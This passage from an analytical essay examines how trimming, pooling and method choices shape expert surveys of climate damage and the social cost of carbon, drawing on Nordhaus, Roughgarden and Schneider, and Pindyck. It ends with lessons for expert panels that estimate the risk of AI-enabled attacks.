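Nordhaus used the trimmed mean in a later analysis of uncertainty in DICE. Analysts trim to stop a few careless or eccentric answers from dominating an average. The three highest answers for 3°C came from the only two natural scientists who answered and the most pessimistic environmental economist. Trimming therefore removed both scientists and halved the panel's average, even though removing equal numbers from each end looks neutral.

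At the low end, trimming removed three people who expected losses of 0.3% or less, whose views differed little from those of the economists who remained. For 6°C of warming by 2090, the same rule would have kept one of the two natural scientists, because that person's answer was only the fourth highest. So whether trimming excludes a discipline can depend on the question.

An analyst can count how many people from each field the trimming removes. If it removes most or all of a field, the analyst should trim within each field or not trim at all.

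Averages that include everyone can also hide the split. The 2014 report of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, plotted the whole survey as one point, a loss of 3.6% at 3°C. Keen and colleagues add that a later literature survey by Nordhaus and a co-author covered only economists, because it searched a database of economics publications. Keen's group is not neutral, since it wants economists' damage estimates rejected as unscientific, but such a search does exclude other disciplines before any averaging begins.

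### From damage estimates to a carbon tax

DICE can calculate an optimal carbon tax, the tax that would lead to the best level of emission cuts under the model's assumptions. In the original model, this tax was $5.24 per ton of carbon in 1995. Roughgarden and Schneider replaced the damage function with the natural scientists' and left the rest of the model unchanged. The optimal taxes were then about six times as high.

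They also pooled the whole panel by fitting a probability distribution to each expert's low, middle and high estimates and combining the 18 distributions with equal weights. They then ran DICE a thousand times with damage functions drawn from the combined distribution. The median tax for 1995 was $22.85 and the mean was $40.42. About a quarter of the runs gave less than the original $5.24, a quarter gave at least $50, and the top 5% gave more than $193.

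Only about a third of the difference between $5.24 and $40.42 came from the panel's higher average damage. The rest came from the model's nonlinearity, because severe damage raises the recommended tax by more than mild damage lowers it. If Roughgarden and Schneider had pooled the inputs first, by putting the panel's average damage into DICE as a single number, they would have missed this effect and got a tax of only about $17.

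Roughgarden and Schneider knew that Keith and others had argued for reporting rival schools separately. They pooled the experts anyway because the separate groups were so small, but they published the disciplines' damage functions next to the combined results. Schneider had been one of the three climate scientists on Nordhaus's panel, so both analyses of the survey involved someone who had taken part in it.

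Part of the split may come from different ideas of what counts as damage. When Roughgarden and Schneider left out the four most extreme respondents, they found that people who expected more damage tended to place more of it outside the standard national accounts, in losses such as species extinctions. One economist on the panel said the existence value of species was irrelevant. Better climate data would not settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

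### Pindyck's larger survey

Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, surveyed a much larger group to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the dollar value of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The US government's estimate at the time was about $40. In 2016, Pindyck emailed 6,833 people who had written highly cited publications on climate change. About 1,000 responded, and 534 answers remained after Pindyck removed unusable ones and outliers.

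Respondents gave the probability that climate change would reduce world output in 50 years by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They also estimated how much slower emissions would have to grow to prevent a loss of 20% or more. Pindyck fitted a probability distribution to the answers and divided the value of avoiding those extreme losses by the emission cuts needed to avoid them.

Pindyck did this in two ways. In one, he fitted a distribution to each person's answers, calculated a social cost of carbon for each person, and averaged the results by field. In the other, he fitted one distribution to all the answers from a field. The table shows the results in dollars per metric ton of carbon dioxide.

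| Method | Economists | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fits, best-fitting distribution for each person | $174 | $316 |
| Group fit, gamma distribution | $149 | $200 |
| Group fit, lognormal distribution | $262 | $260 |
| Group fit, Fréchet distribution | $348 | $270 |

The individual fits suggest that climate scientists are much more worried than economists. The group fits give a smaller gap, almost none, or one in the opposite direction. The three distributions assign different probabilities to extreme losses, with the Fréchet assigning the highest. All three fit each field's answers about equally well, so the answers can't be used to choose between them.

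Discount rates also affect the comparison. A discount rate sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one, so a lower rate makes future damage more costly. The individual fits used 3% for everyone. The group fits used each field's average, 2.7% for economists and 3.1% for climate scientists, which raised the economists' figures relative to the climate scientists'. To compare beliefs about damage, an analyst should hold the discount rate fixed.

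For policy, Pindyck puts the social cost of carbon closer to $80 if one removes outliers and gives more weight to economists and to respondents who are confident in their probabilities. It is closer to $200 if one treats all respondents equally. Pindyck leaves the choice to the reader.

The discipline weights explain little of that difference. Pindyck got estimates of $67 to $86 by selecting confident respondents from every field and trimming more of the extreme answers. Economists as a group were well above $80 in every row of the table. The choice between $80 and $200 therefore depends mostly on whether to rely on confident respondents and discard outliers. Confidence is a doubtful guide because the survey had no test questions to show whether confident respondents were more accurate.

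The choice of method doesn't matter for some decisions. Every figure is well above $40, so both fields' answers supported raising the official estimate. Both would also support a project that cuts emissions for $100 a ton. Under the individual fits, only one field's answers would support a project that costs $250 a ton.

Only about 9% of the people Pindyck contacted gave usable answers. He acknowledges that people with strong views may have been more likely to respond, and may have exaggerated their answers to influence policy.

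Later estimates have mostly risen. *Gauging economic consensus on climate change* surveyed 738 economists who had published on climate and found them more alarmed than five years earlier. The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed raising its estimate of the social cost of a ton of carbon dioxide from $51 to $190 in 2022, and that Bilal and Känzig have since calculated $1,056. These changes bring economists closer to the natural scientists on Nordhaus's panel, but they are still changes of opinion. Roughgarden and Schneider point out that really testing the two sides would mean letting the planet warm.

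### How far the comparison with AI risk holds

Climate scientists study the source of the harm and economists study what it would damage, so an estimate of climate damage needs both kinds of knowledge, just as an estimate of an AI-enabled attack does. In both cases, the panels are often small, a routine step such as trimming can remove a whole field's estimates, and the outcome that would show who is right is the one everybody wants to avoid.

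The climate surveys measured a split between disciplines, however imperfectly, but nobody seems to have published a comparable survey about AI-enabled attacks. The climate case shows how a split can affect a decision, but it isn't evidence that machine learning researchers and domain scientists disagree, or that the more worried group would be right.

A government can set a carbon tax at any value and adjust it every few years, so an error in the weights makes the tax somewhat too high or too low. But a limit on AI risk leads to a yes-or-no decision, which a small change in the weights can reverse. Regulators can reduce this problem by having systems released in stages or by requiring stronger safeguards as the risk estimate rises.

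The disagreement is also easier to isolate in DICE, because Roughgarden and Schneider could represent each discipline by changing a single formula. In a model of an attack, the disciplines may disagree about many nodes at once. Attackers can also adapt to the regulator's actions, for example by switching to a method that screening doesn't catch, so a measure both groups support today may stop working.

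Evidence about AI can arrive much faster than evidence about climate damage. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks, whereas climate economists have had to wait decades for comparable evidence. But AI trial results also go out of date quickly, so it makes sense to give any decision based on a split panel an expiry date, and to collect new estimates when a more capable system or a new trial appears.
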